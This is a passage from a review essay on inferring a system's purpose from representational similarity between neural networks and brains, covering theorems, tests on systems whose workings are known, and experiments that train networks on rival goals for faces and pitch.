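Practical networks are nonlinear. A common hidden unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes on positive signals and outputs zero for negative ones. Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for such networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network gave every training image the same label as before.

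They also changed eight trained networks in ways that preserve their function exactly, such as adding units that the readout ignores, or duplicating a unit and halving the readout weights of both copies. They then added noise. As in the linear case, the expanded networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the noise was in the weights, although duplication did less harm because the copies' errors partly averaged out. The simulations extend the dissociation to one simple kind of nonlinear network, but they do not prove that robustness forces a unique representation there.

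Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, supplied some of the missing mathematics for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of function-preserving weight changes can alter the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Each similarity matrix therefore splits into an essential part, which the function requires, and an auxiliary part, which can grow as the network gains spare units. They also found conditions under which choosing the smallest weights makes the similarity matrix unique, as in the linear case.

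One example is XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training from random starting weights produced six different networks with two hidden units each, which fall into two families. All six give the correct output on the four inputs that define the task, but the two families respond differently to other inputs, and their similarity matrices are almost uncorrelated. These dissimilar representations arose from ordinary training on the same objective.

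Theiss and colleagues then added spare units to a network from one family, without changing its function, until its similarity matrix closely matched that of a network from the other family. Almost all of the match came from the spare units. A brain recording may also include neurons that contribute nothing to the function under study, and RSA counts their activity along with the rest.

### Computing on encrypted data

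Cryptography provides the limiting case. Suppose two colleagues want a clerk to add the numbers 12 and 30 without learning either one. Each colleague adds a secret random number to their own and gives the clerk only the last two digits of the sum. If the secrets are 57 and 81, the clerk receives 69 and 11 and returns 80. The colleagues then add their secrets to get 138, keep the last two digits, and subtract 38 from 80 to get 42. The clerk has added the numbers correctly, but the digits the clerk saw reveal nothing about either number.

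Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation made of additions and multiplications. Each step of the encrypted calculation produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. A linear probe would find none of the unencrypted quantities in the system, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) would find no resemblance to an unencrypted system that does the same thing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses homomorphic encryption, though the article is mainly about networks that represent some features far more strongly than others they also use.

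The possibility of computing on encrypted data mostly weakens negative findings, because a failed probe or a low similarity score doesn't show that a system lacks the information or computes something else. Brains are unlikely to work this way, though, since such computation is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may be one reason real systems have simpler representations that more often resemble one another.

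### What similarity can guarantee

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) proved that a strong enough form of representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input. This theorem seems to contradict Braun and colleagues.

Let X be the input, and Z₁ and Z₂ the representations that two networks form of it. Almudévar and Ortega call the representations similar if

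I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

which means that anyone who knows one representation would learn nothing more about the input from the other. Functional similarity on a task Y has the same definition with Y in place of X. The theorem follows because the correct answer to the task is itself calculated from the input, and calculation cannot create information. If Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁ about the whole picture, it adds nothing about whether the picture contains a dog.

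This definition ignores how hard the information is to extract, so an encrypted representation would count as similar to the original. Almudévar and Ortega therefore proved a second version about usable information, which is what a chosen family of readouts, such as linear ones, can extract. In this version, members of that family must be able to convert each representation into the other without loss, and the combination of any two conversions in a row must also belong to the family.

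The contradiction is only apparent, because Almudévar and Ortega's "functional similarity" compares what the best possible readouts could extract from each representation, not what the networks' own readouts do extract. The adding and subtracting networks have identical hidden layers, which could support either task, so the networks count as functionally similar for both. They still give different outputs because one has the readout [1 1] and the other has [1 −1]. The theorem covers only information that later stages can use, which Baker and colleagues distinguish from information that those stages do use.

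Almudévar and Ortega tested the idea on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition models. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained adaptor. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the joined model became almost certain to keep more than 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity did equally well, so high similarity was sufficient but not necessary. The tests paired only models of the same broad type, and the proofs assume that a given input always produces the same activity, which is not true of neurons.

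The theorem also requires a perfect conversion in both directions. An encoding model tests only the direction from the network to the brain. Recordings are too noisy and incomplete for a perfect score, and the theorem doesn't cover imperfect ones, such as a correlation of 0.4.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) examines whether similar representations show that two networks use the same algorithm. The method generates variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first. The score, called congruity, is near 1 when the two sets of variants can't be distinguished by similarity and near 0 when they always can.

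Sun and Toneva tested the method on a task with known answers. A network had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They devised six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

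In a second test, language models completed sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families do this with different internal mechanisms. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them.

Sun and Toneva also proved bounds. Let d_repr be the distance between two networks' representations and d_alg the distance between their algorithms, which compares the sets of networks that could implement each one. Then

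(d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ d_alg ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The κ terms measure how much the implementations of each algorithm vary. If an algorithm's description is loose enough to fit very different networks, κ is large, and the algorithms may differ even when d_repr is zero. The δ terms measure how far each layer's activity is from being linearly convertible to and from the output. L is the most a small change in the mechanism can alter the representation, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the mechanism from the representation.

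The remaining term, Δ, is a limit on how much the two networks' outputs differ on the task. Sun and Toneva assume only that some such limit exists. If Δ is large, the two bounds are too far apart to be very informative, so the result is most useful for networks that already compute nearly the same function. The result therefore concerns Marr's middle level, that of algorithm and representation. The sorting and counting networks all did the same task, and the low congruity between them correctly reflected their different algorithms.

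### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a reason to expect systems with the same goal to resemble each other. They argue that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell a square from a triangle on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories. They define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. They say this definition makes the principle a tautology, but they use it to advise neuroscientists to study brains and networks on difficult, natural tasks instead of simplified ones, ideally with networks only just large enough to succeed.

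The argument fails when something other than the task constrained the structure. A brain structure may be the same across many species because development or limited genetic variation ruled out the alternatives, even though the task was easy. There would then be no reason to expect an artificial network trained on that task to resemble the brain structure.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of nonlinear units a layer needs to solve it. Suppose linear maps perfectly match two networks at two adjacent layers. Then the fraction of the first network's units with an individual counterpart in the second is at least this minimum divided by the number of units in the layer. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent of the units must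 match one to one.

A further theorem shows that if two networks' final layers match up to a linear map, and neither network has redundant units, then their earlier layers almost always match too. Weights drawn at random have zero probability of being an exception. Trained weights aren't drawn at random, however, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptions. They also leave open how close real networks and brains come to having no redundancy, though they speculate that evolution favours a lack of redundancy because it saves energy.

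Raw RSA scores may be low even where the theorems hold, because one network may have ten copies of a unit that another has only once. The extra copies change the similarity matrix without affecting the one-to-one match. Yamins and Nayebi use the work of Theiss and colleagues to separate a core matrix, for which the theorems hold, from the part that redundancy adds.

These theorems derive shared representation from shared function, whereas Huth's question is about the reverse inference. In terms of Bayes' rule, a hard task raises P(S | G), the chance of high similarity given a shared goal. The strength of the inference also depends on P(S | not G), the chance of high similarity when the goals differ. Cao and Yamins argue that this second probability is small because neurons in the visual system have such complex responses that a network is unlikely to predict them by luck. They point out that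 untrained networks and the wrong layers of trained networks predict these responses less well. Those controls rule out luck, but they don't include an equally capable network trained for a different purpose, a comparison Cao and Yamins recommend elsewhere in the article.

Their definition of difficulty also leaves a system's purpose ambiguous, because any system that solves the harder task solves the easier one as well. If a brain region closely resembles a network trained on 1,000 categories, its purpose could still be some easier task that every such network can do, such as telling animals from everything else.

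### Shared information and opposite goals

A goalkeeper and a striker both need to predict where the ball will go, although the striker wants it in the net and the goalkeeper wants to keep it out. Their brains may represent the ball's path in the same way, and a good probe could read the path from either. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem would correctly imply that either representation could serve either player.

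Minimum-norm networks have this problem too. Changing the readout of the minimum-norm adding network from [1.19 0] to [−1.19 0] makes it compute the negative of the sum. Its norm is still the minimum, and every entry of its similarity matrix is still 0.71. The formulas of Braun and colleagues imply the same for all minimum-norm solutions: reversing the sign of every output leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. If a later stage chooses the option with the highest output, it will choose the largest sum when it uses the original network and the smallest when it uses the changed one. The two networks differ only in their readout weights and outputs, so comparing their hidden layers would not reveal the difference.

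## Analyses tested on systems whose workings are known

Proofs show what an analysis could get wrong, but not how it performs on a system built or trained to do a job. Researchers can test its performance by applying it to a system they already understand and comparing the result with what they know.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate every one. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up. They treated the three video games as an animal's behaviours, and each transistor's switch from off to on as a neuron's spike.

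Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would lead to this description.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
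|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a state and transistors that invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one of the games needed | These transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add |
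| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors with strong preferences for certain brightnesses | These transistors have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
| Looking for joint patterns in 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in real neurons | How simply the transistors interact |
| Averaging activity within regions of the chip | Rhythms that differed between regions and resembled brain rhythms | The rhythms are by-products and reveal little about the flow of information |
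| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which is correct | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two independent parts of the decoder |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Components that followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

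The experiment with disabled transistors comes closest to a mistake about purpose. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong when disabled belongs to a circuit with some general job, which only Donkey Kong happened to need before its first frame. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would therefore misstate its purpose. The game itself is a program that the chip reads from memory, so even a complete account of the transistors would leave out what the chip was being used for.

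Jonas and Kording think the same experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They point out that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because it is hard to find a behaviour that needs only one kind of computation. They also say they could have searched for adders if a theory had predicted that the chip contained some.

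Jonas and Kording concluded that their results fell well short of understanding the chip, but this is a judgement, since they had no score for understanding. They describe the study as a test of the naïve use of these methods, and an expert who combined several methods might have done better. Brains are also noisier than processors, work far more in parallel and have many types of cell. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to think that the methods work better on brains. They did not compare the chip with a second system whose goal was known, so the study did not test whether a system's goal can be inferred from such a similarity.

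### Picking out a known network

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the comparisons themselves. They first scored 15 artificial networks on how well each predicted recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, and others were transformers, which use attention to combine information from distant parts of the image. Despite these differences, the scores had standard deviations of only 0.021 in visual area V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where the three best networks had a first stage built to mimic V1.

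Either the networks were equally good models of the cortex, or the method could not tell them apart. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the monkey recordings with the activity of an artificial network, the target, and tested which of six candidate architectures predicted it best. One candidate always had the target's architecture and had usually learned from the same images, starting from different random weights. This problem was easier than the one neuroscientists face, because the activity contained no noise, the correct architecture was among the candidates, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units per layer, whereas single-neuron recordings often cover a few hundred neurons.

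Regression gave the highest score to the correct architecture for most layers, but to a wrong one for several layers in three of the networks. For some layers of ResNet18, which passes signals only forwards, the best match was CORnet-S, a recurrent network in which activity also feeds back. If the target had been a brain, the same result would have suggested feedback connections that weren't there. Han and colleagues note that an earlier study had argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly on the basis of such scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) always ranked the correct architecture first, but sometimes only narrowly.

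Han and colleagues measured how well a score singles out the right candidate with an identifiability index:

index = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the score of the matching architecture and r is the average score of the others. If the matching network scores 0.80 and its rivals average 0.60, the index is 0.20 / 1.40, or about 0.14. An index of zero means that the match scores no better than the average rival. A positive index does not guarantee the right choice, because r is an average. Five rivals could average 0.60 even if one of them scored 0.90 and beat the correct network.

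The index was higher for photographs and images of synthetic objects than for the images of textures and noise that a standard benchmark uses for V1 and V2. Photographs scored higher even in the early layers that researchers usually compare with those areas. But the set of textures and noise contained only 135 images, compared with at least 3,000 in each of the others, which may explain part of the difference.

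A list of candidate models for the brain will almost certainly not include the brain's exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore removed the target's architecture from the list and tested whether the scores could at least identify its family. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two families' scores overlapped heavily and did not differ significantly for 10 of the target layers under regression, or for 15 under CKA.

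These experiments test whether researchers can recover a network's architecture, not its goal. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the experiments provide no estimate of P(S | not G), the chance of high similarity when the goals differ. If a hard task has few solutions, as Cao and Yamins argue, even architectures this different should produce similar scores when they share that task.

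Noise makes identification harder still. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) studied 20 vision networks that differed in architecture and training task. They fitted a linear transformation of each network's activity to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial answers that varied as much as people's do, fitted all 20 networks to those answers, and checked whether the network that had produced them fitted best. Guessing would identify the right network 5 per cent of the time. Accuracy improved with more data but never reached 80 per cent, even with millions of answers.

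The errors were systematic, and some networks tended to be chosen as the best match for answers that others had generated. Avitan and Golan trace much of the problem to the linear transformation. It makes the networks better at predicting people than a rigid comparison does, but it also changes which pictures a network treats as alike, which makes the networks harder to tell apart.

Researchers can also run such tests in advance to choose a comparison method. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a simulated population of mice in which each mouse is a copy of the same network, trained from different starting weights. A good method should match the same area across individuals while still distinguishing different areas.

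As another remedy, Han and colleagues suggest designing stimuli on which the candidates disagree. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) did this with six networks that shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks. It compared the networks with people's judgements of how different two faces look. On randomly chosen, front-facing artificial faces, no network did significantly better than another. On pairs of faces chosen to make the networks disagree, their performance differed clearly. Among the three networks trained only on artificial faces, the one trained to infer a face's shape, texture, pose and lighting predicted people's judgements better than those trained to identify faces or to reconstruct the image. A tie between training objectives may therefore reflect the choice of stimuli.

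### Features that dominate the activity

A comparison can misrepresent what a network does even when there is no noise and every unit is recorded. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether four other digits contained an odd number of 1s. The remaining 27 digits were irrelevant. Each feature had its own output, and the trained networks computed both correctly on lists that were not in the training data.

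The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. Let φ(I) be the activity for input I, after subtracting the average activity, and let f(I) be the value of the feature. If W is the best linear prediction of the activity from the feature, the share of variance the feature explains is

R² = 1 − E‖W f(I) − φ(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖²

where E is the average over inputs. Lampinen and colleagues report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. In a plot of the two directions in which activity varied most, the inputs formed two clusters according to the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible effect. Keeping only those two directions left the network perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one.

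An intervention confirmed that the network used both signals. The researchers calculated the average change in activity associated with each feature, then added it to the network's activity or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature on every input, and it affected the answer about the other feature only when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the other one.

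An invented network with two units shows how this imbalance affects RSA. The easy feature sets the first unit to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets the second to 1 or −1. The easy feature then explains 90 per cent of the variance and the hard one 10 per cent, but each can be read perfectly from the sign of its unit. RSA can be used to compare this network with one that has only the first unit and one that has only the second.

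| | Two-task network | Easy-task network | Hard-task network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs that differ only in the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Distance between inputs that differ only in the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance between inputs that differ in both | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |
| Correlation with the two-task network's distances | 1 | 0.998 | −0.44 |

Similarly, trained networks that computed both features looked very much like networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that RSA reliably reflects function only when a constraint forces a unique similarity matrix.

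Unlike the experiments on architecture, these are directly relevant to training objectives. Anyone who treated the two-task network as the unknown system and looked for its closest match would conclude that its goal was the easy task. The network does perform that task, but the conclusion would leave out the one that took longer to learn. For the networks trained on several hard tasks, the closest match could be a network that performs none of those tasks.

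### Why the easy feature dominates

Networks usually learn easy features first, and features they learn first tend to take up more of the activity. To test whether this order explains why easy features take up more activity than hard ones, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then introduced the easy one. The easy feature still took up more of the activity, but by a smaller margin.

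The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, while the easy feature has only one natural representation, apart from linear changes. To compute the XOR of X and Y, for example, a network can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". The two methods need different intermediate signals, and no linear change converts one set into the other. A network may therefore devote a lot of activity to computing the hard feature, with little of that activity tracking the feature's final value. Two networks may also compute the feature differently and so have dissimilar representations, as the XOR networks of Theiss and colleagues did.

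To include these intermediate signals, the researchers predicted the activity from every possible pattern of the digits relevant to the hard feature, instead of from the feature's value alone. This closed the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, some of which slightly favoured that feature, but not in networks that had learned both features together. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions therefore together explain most of the imbalance.

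The bias also depended on factors other than difficulty. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples took up less of the activity than equally difficult features present in half of them. In transformers, features that appeared earlier in the network's output took up more than later ones. The direction of the bias also varied. Some image networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly, but ResNets favoured shape, the hardest. The small networks eventually developed a slight bias towards the hard feature when they were trained with a common method called Adam and units were randomly switched off during training. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias in a brain by assuming that it always favours easy features.

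A strong signal may not come from training. In untrained networks, a linear readout could already recover the easy feature at least 98 per cent of the time, so finding that feature in a trained network would be weak evidence of what the network had been trained to do.

### Other metrics and interventions

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a similarity measure less dependent on signal size would be enough to avoid the problem. Replacing straight-line distance with the angle between patterns gave similar results, and measures that match units one to one still rely on correlations that strong signals can dominate. Ignoring signal size would create a different bias, because much of a network's activity is noise. For example, the small network's two outputs can depend on at most two directions in its last hidden layer, so variation in every other direction does not affect them.

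Interventions provide better evidence that a network uses a signal, but researchers must choose which signal to change. They usually find candidates with the same analyses that favour strong signals, so they may never test weak ones. A large intervention can also overwhelm other signals that normally contribute to the behaviour. Researchers may then conclude that the altered signal is the only cause when it is one of several.

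Lampinen and colleagues still think that representational analysis is useful. The strong signal in their networks was a real cause of behaviour, and the two-task and easy-task networks looked alike because they shared a computation. But the biases may leave the analysis incomplete. They mainly recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, across varied conditions, and then checking which parts of it the known signals can explain. In the small networks, this would quickly show that the easy signal does not explain all of the behaviour, because changing it does not change the answers about the hard feature. The check would be much harder with an animal, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

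The experiments used small networks and artificial data, and brains may have different biases because they learn by different rules and have to save energy. But if simple features also dominate brain recordings, a model could predict most of the variance in a region while missing the signals that matter most for the region's function. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why very different AI models predict the brain about equally well. Activity in all these models may mostly reflect simple or common features that a network would learn under any objective. In that case, a good match between a model and the brain would be weak evidence that they share a goal.

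A noise ceiling based on differences between people could hide the same problem. The networks trained on hard tasks predicted one another poorly although they all did the same job, so a ceiling based on them would have been so low that a model could reach it without being able to do the job.

### A standard set of simulated circuits

Most of these tests used systems that one research group chose for a single study. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared set of systems for testing models that infer a circuit's dynamics, the rules by which its activity changes over time. Developers had often tested such models on mathematical systems like the Lorenz attractor, which moves in complicated ways but has no inputs and performs no task. Versteeg and colleagues instead trained networks on tasks and simulated neurons' spikes from the networks'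 activity. A developer can fit a model to the spikes and then compare the dynamics it infers with those of the original network.

The benchmark began with three tasks. In the simplest, a network receives positive and negative pulses on three channels and has to remember the sign of the last pulse on each. Trained networks typically store the eight possible combinations of signs as eight stable patterns of activity, arranged like the corners of a cube. The second task combines 15 short cognitive tests. In the third, a network uses six simulated muscles to move an arm to a target and has to correct for unexpected pushes.

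Researchers usually judge a model by how well it reproduces recorded activity. Versteeg and colleagues identify three ways a model can fail, only one of which is certain to lower its score on that measure.

| Failure | What happens | How the benchmark detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | The model misses part of the true activity | It compares predicted and true firing rates |
| Feature invention | The model adds internal activity that the circuit does not have | It tests whether the true internal activity can predict the model's |
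| Dynamical misattribution | The model credits outside inputs with changes that the circuit produces itself, or the reverse | It compares inferred and true inputs |

To demonstrate the first two, they fitted 30 models of different sizes to the memory task. The smallest underfitted, and the largest had spurious features. Earlier work had found that models with spurious features often reproduce the data better than models without them, so the best-scoring model can be a wrong account of the circuit.

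The third failure matters most for deciding what a circuit does. Versteeg and colleagues fitted models that had to infer the circuit's inputs as well as its dynamics. Some recovered the internal activity almost exactly but got the inputs badly wrong. Only models with accurate inputs reproduced the expected arrangement of stable patterns. In the others, a steady memory could come from an inferred outside signal that kept supplying it. A circuit that stores a memory can show the same activity as one that merely follows such a signal.

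For the first two failures, the benchmark includes substitute measures that work on real recordings, where the truth is unknown. These agreed closely with the measures that rely on knowing the truth. Versteeg and colleagues have no such substitute for checking inferred inputs and make finding one a priority. They hope that accurate dynamics will eventually let researchers infer the computation a circuit performs, but the benchmark does not score that inference. Blind audits of AI models with a planted objective come closer to testing it, because the auditors have to name the objective.

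## Training networks on rival goals and comparing the results

Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) make the best case for inferring the brain's goals from artificial networks in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, the article that Huth's slide cites. They point out that neuroscientists have long described what the brain does, and increasingly explain how, but less often ask why it works the way it does. They propose to answer that question by finding which training objectives give a network the characteristics of a person doing the same task.

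Suppose researchers suspect that some feature of human perception exists because people need to recognise faces. Networks trained to recognise faces should then develop the feature, and networks trained on rival goals should not. The second result matters more, because a resemblance to human perception favours one goal only if rival goals would seldom produce it. Almost any network trained on photographs learns to detect edges, for example, so finding edge detectors in a face-recognition network is not evidence that people detect edges in order to recognise faces.

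Researchers can't rerun human evolution without the need to tell faces apart, but they can retrain a network with a different objective. Training can stand in for evolution as long as the task has similar effects on the systems the two processes produce, even if the processes themselves don't match step by step.

### Recognising faces

Turning an image upside down impairs people's recognition of faces more than their recognition of other objects. Psychologists call this the face inversion effect and have long taken it as evidence that face recognition is special. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked whether the effect results from optimisation for recognising faces or is a by-product of a general system for recognising objects.

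Convolutional networks trained to recognise faces showed the inversion effect. Like people, they also did worse on faces from less familiar races. Untrained networks and networks trained to classify objects showed neither effect.

That comparison does not rule out the possibility that seeing many upright faces is enough to produce the human-like effects, because a face-trained network has also seen far more faces than an object-trained one. Dobs and colleagues therefore trained further networks to classify objects and to detect faces, that is, to report that a picture contains a face without identifying the person. They matched the amount of experience with faces, and the effects still did not appear. This is the most informative control in the experiment because it separates the goal of identifying people from exposure to their faces.

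A network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars. Networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones, the reverse of the human effect. So the inversion effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to faces, and it fits any system optimised to distinguish similar things that it usually sees one way up. If researchers found the effect in an unfamiliar system, they could infer that kind of goal, but they would need other evidence to tell whether the things were faces or cars.

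### Faces and objects in one network

The same approach can be used to study a system's internal organisation as well as patterns of performance such as the inversion effect. Brain imaging shows that some areas of the visual cortex respond more to faces than to other things. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs et al., 2022) investigated why the cortex is specialised in this way.

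According to The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*, the researchers trained a single network with more than 100 million adjustable parameters to identify 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units harmed the recognition of faces or of objects, but not both. Damage to an early layer, which handles basic geometry, harmed both equally. The network had therefore developed separate machinery for the two tasks in its deeper layers, though its design did not require this. This evidence is stronger than a similarity score would have been because it came from interventions.

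Dobs and colleagues concluded that the separation comes from having to do both tasks well. With faces, they had trained the network only to identify people, not to read emotions. The experiment therefore shows that identifying people is enough to produce a separate system for faces, but the brain's face areas could serve other purposes too.

When the team trained a network to categorise foods, they expected no separation, because nobody had found a specialised food area in the visual cortex. The network separated food anyway, and other teams later found areas specialised for food in the human brain. This is better evidence for the method than a match with a known result, because the researchers could not have adjusted the network to fit a finding that didn't yet exist.

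### Hearing pitch

The most detailed experiment of this kind concerns hearing. A musical note contains a fundamental frequency, the rate at which its waveform repeats, and harmonics at whole-number multiples of that frequency. Pitch is how people perceive the fundamental. Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021), in *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, trained networks to estimate the fundamental from 2.1 million clips of speech and musical instruments, each a twentieth of a second long and mixed with background noise. The networks received the simulated activity of 100 auditory nerve fibres rather than the sound itself, and had to choose which of 700 narrow frequency bands between 80 and 1,000 Hz contained the fundamental.

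Saddler and colleagues trained 400 architectures and tested the ten best on five classic experiments originally run on human listeners. The training data included none of the artificial tones from these experiments, and the researchers had not fitted the networks to human answers. The networks reproduced all five results at least roughly. For example, like people, they distinguished pitches well when a tone contained its lower harmonics and poorly when it contained only high ones. In four of the five experiments, architectures that were better at estimating pitch in natural sounds also behaved more like people.

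The team then retrained the ten best architectures after changing either the simulated ear or the sounds.

| Change before training | Result |
|---|---|
| Nerve fibres follow only slow vibrations, losing the timing of fast ones | Pitch discrimination is worse and less human-like |
| Frequency filters in the ear are twice as broad or twice as narrow | Little change in most results |
| Filters learned in training replace the simulated ear | Less human-like in two of the five experiments |
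| No background noise | Networks rely on the lowest harmonics and largely lose the "missing fundamental" illusion |
| Artificial tones with unnatural spectra, stronger at high frequencies | Discrimination is poor with low harmonics and good with high ones, the reverse of the human pattern |

In the missing fundamental illusion, people hear a note's pitch even when the sound contains only its higher harmonics. Networks trained in noise could do this too. Saddler and colleagues suggest that noise makes the ability useful because it sometimes masks the lowest harmonics. The reversal in the last row was almost complete, with a correlation of −0.98 between the networks' results and people's. This reversal also counts against a traditional explanation that people rely on low harmonics because the ear cannot separate the high ones, since the networks with reversed results had the same simulated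 ear as the human-like ones.

*Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* (2023) describes this work as an attempt to explain why pitch perception is as it is, whereas most research examines how the auditory system represents pitch. Researchers had already proposed that the sounds around us explain many features of pitch, and the networks made it possible to compare that proposal quantitatively with human performance.

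The controls establish less than those in the face experiments, because every network in the table was trained on the same task, estimating the fundamental frequency. The comparisons show that human pitch perception is adapted to natural sounds, heard in noise, through an ear with precise timing. They don't test whether a network trained for another purpose, such as recognising speakers by their voices, would behave the same way. If it did, the five experiments could not show which of the two purposes had shaped human hearing. Saddler and colleagues suspect that many tasks shaped the ear, because networks that learned their own filters when trained only on pitch did not end up with human-like ones.

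### Effects that appear without training

Some human-like effects need no training objective. Kanwisher and colleagues acknowledge that untrained networks show a few of them, and cite *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (2021), which recasts several findings about human vision as comparisons of distance that researchers can make in any network. One finding is the Thatcher effect. If someone turns the eyes and mouth of a portrait upside down, the result looks grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. Let d_upright be the distance between a network's responses to the normal and altered faces when both are upright, and d_inverted the same distance when both are upside down. The index is

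(d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

If the distances are 6 and 4, the index is 0.2. People have a positive index. A representation that copied the brightness of each pixel would score zero, because turning both pictures over doesn't change how much they differ. A positive score must therefore come from the network's processing.

The same measurement can be made before training, when a network's weights are still random. An effect already present then probably comes from the architecture, so an untrained network is a necessary control. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) uses random networks to study how selective responses to faces could be innate, and describes earlier work in which such networks could classify images or repair corrupted ones. In a brain, though, evolution also shaped the architecture, so an effect that comes from it may still have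 a purpose. Training networks on candidate tasks will not reveal that purpose.

### Grid cells

In the experiments on faces and pitch, researchers varied the training and found that the human-like effects appeared with some kinds of training and not with others. For grid cells, researchers first reported the match and only later tested how much it depended on the goal.

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that feeds into the hippocampus. It fires whenever the animal is at one of many places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Grid cells belong to modules. Within a module, all the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift in position. Each animal has a handful of modules with different spacings. Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its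 own movements.

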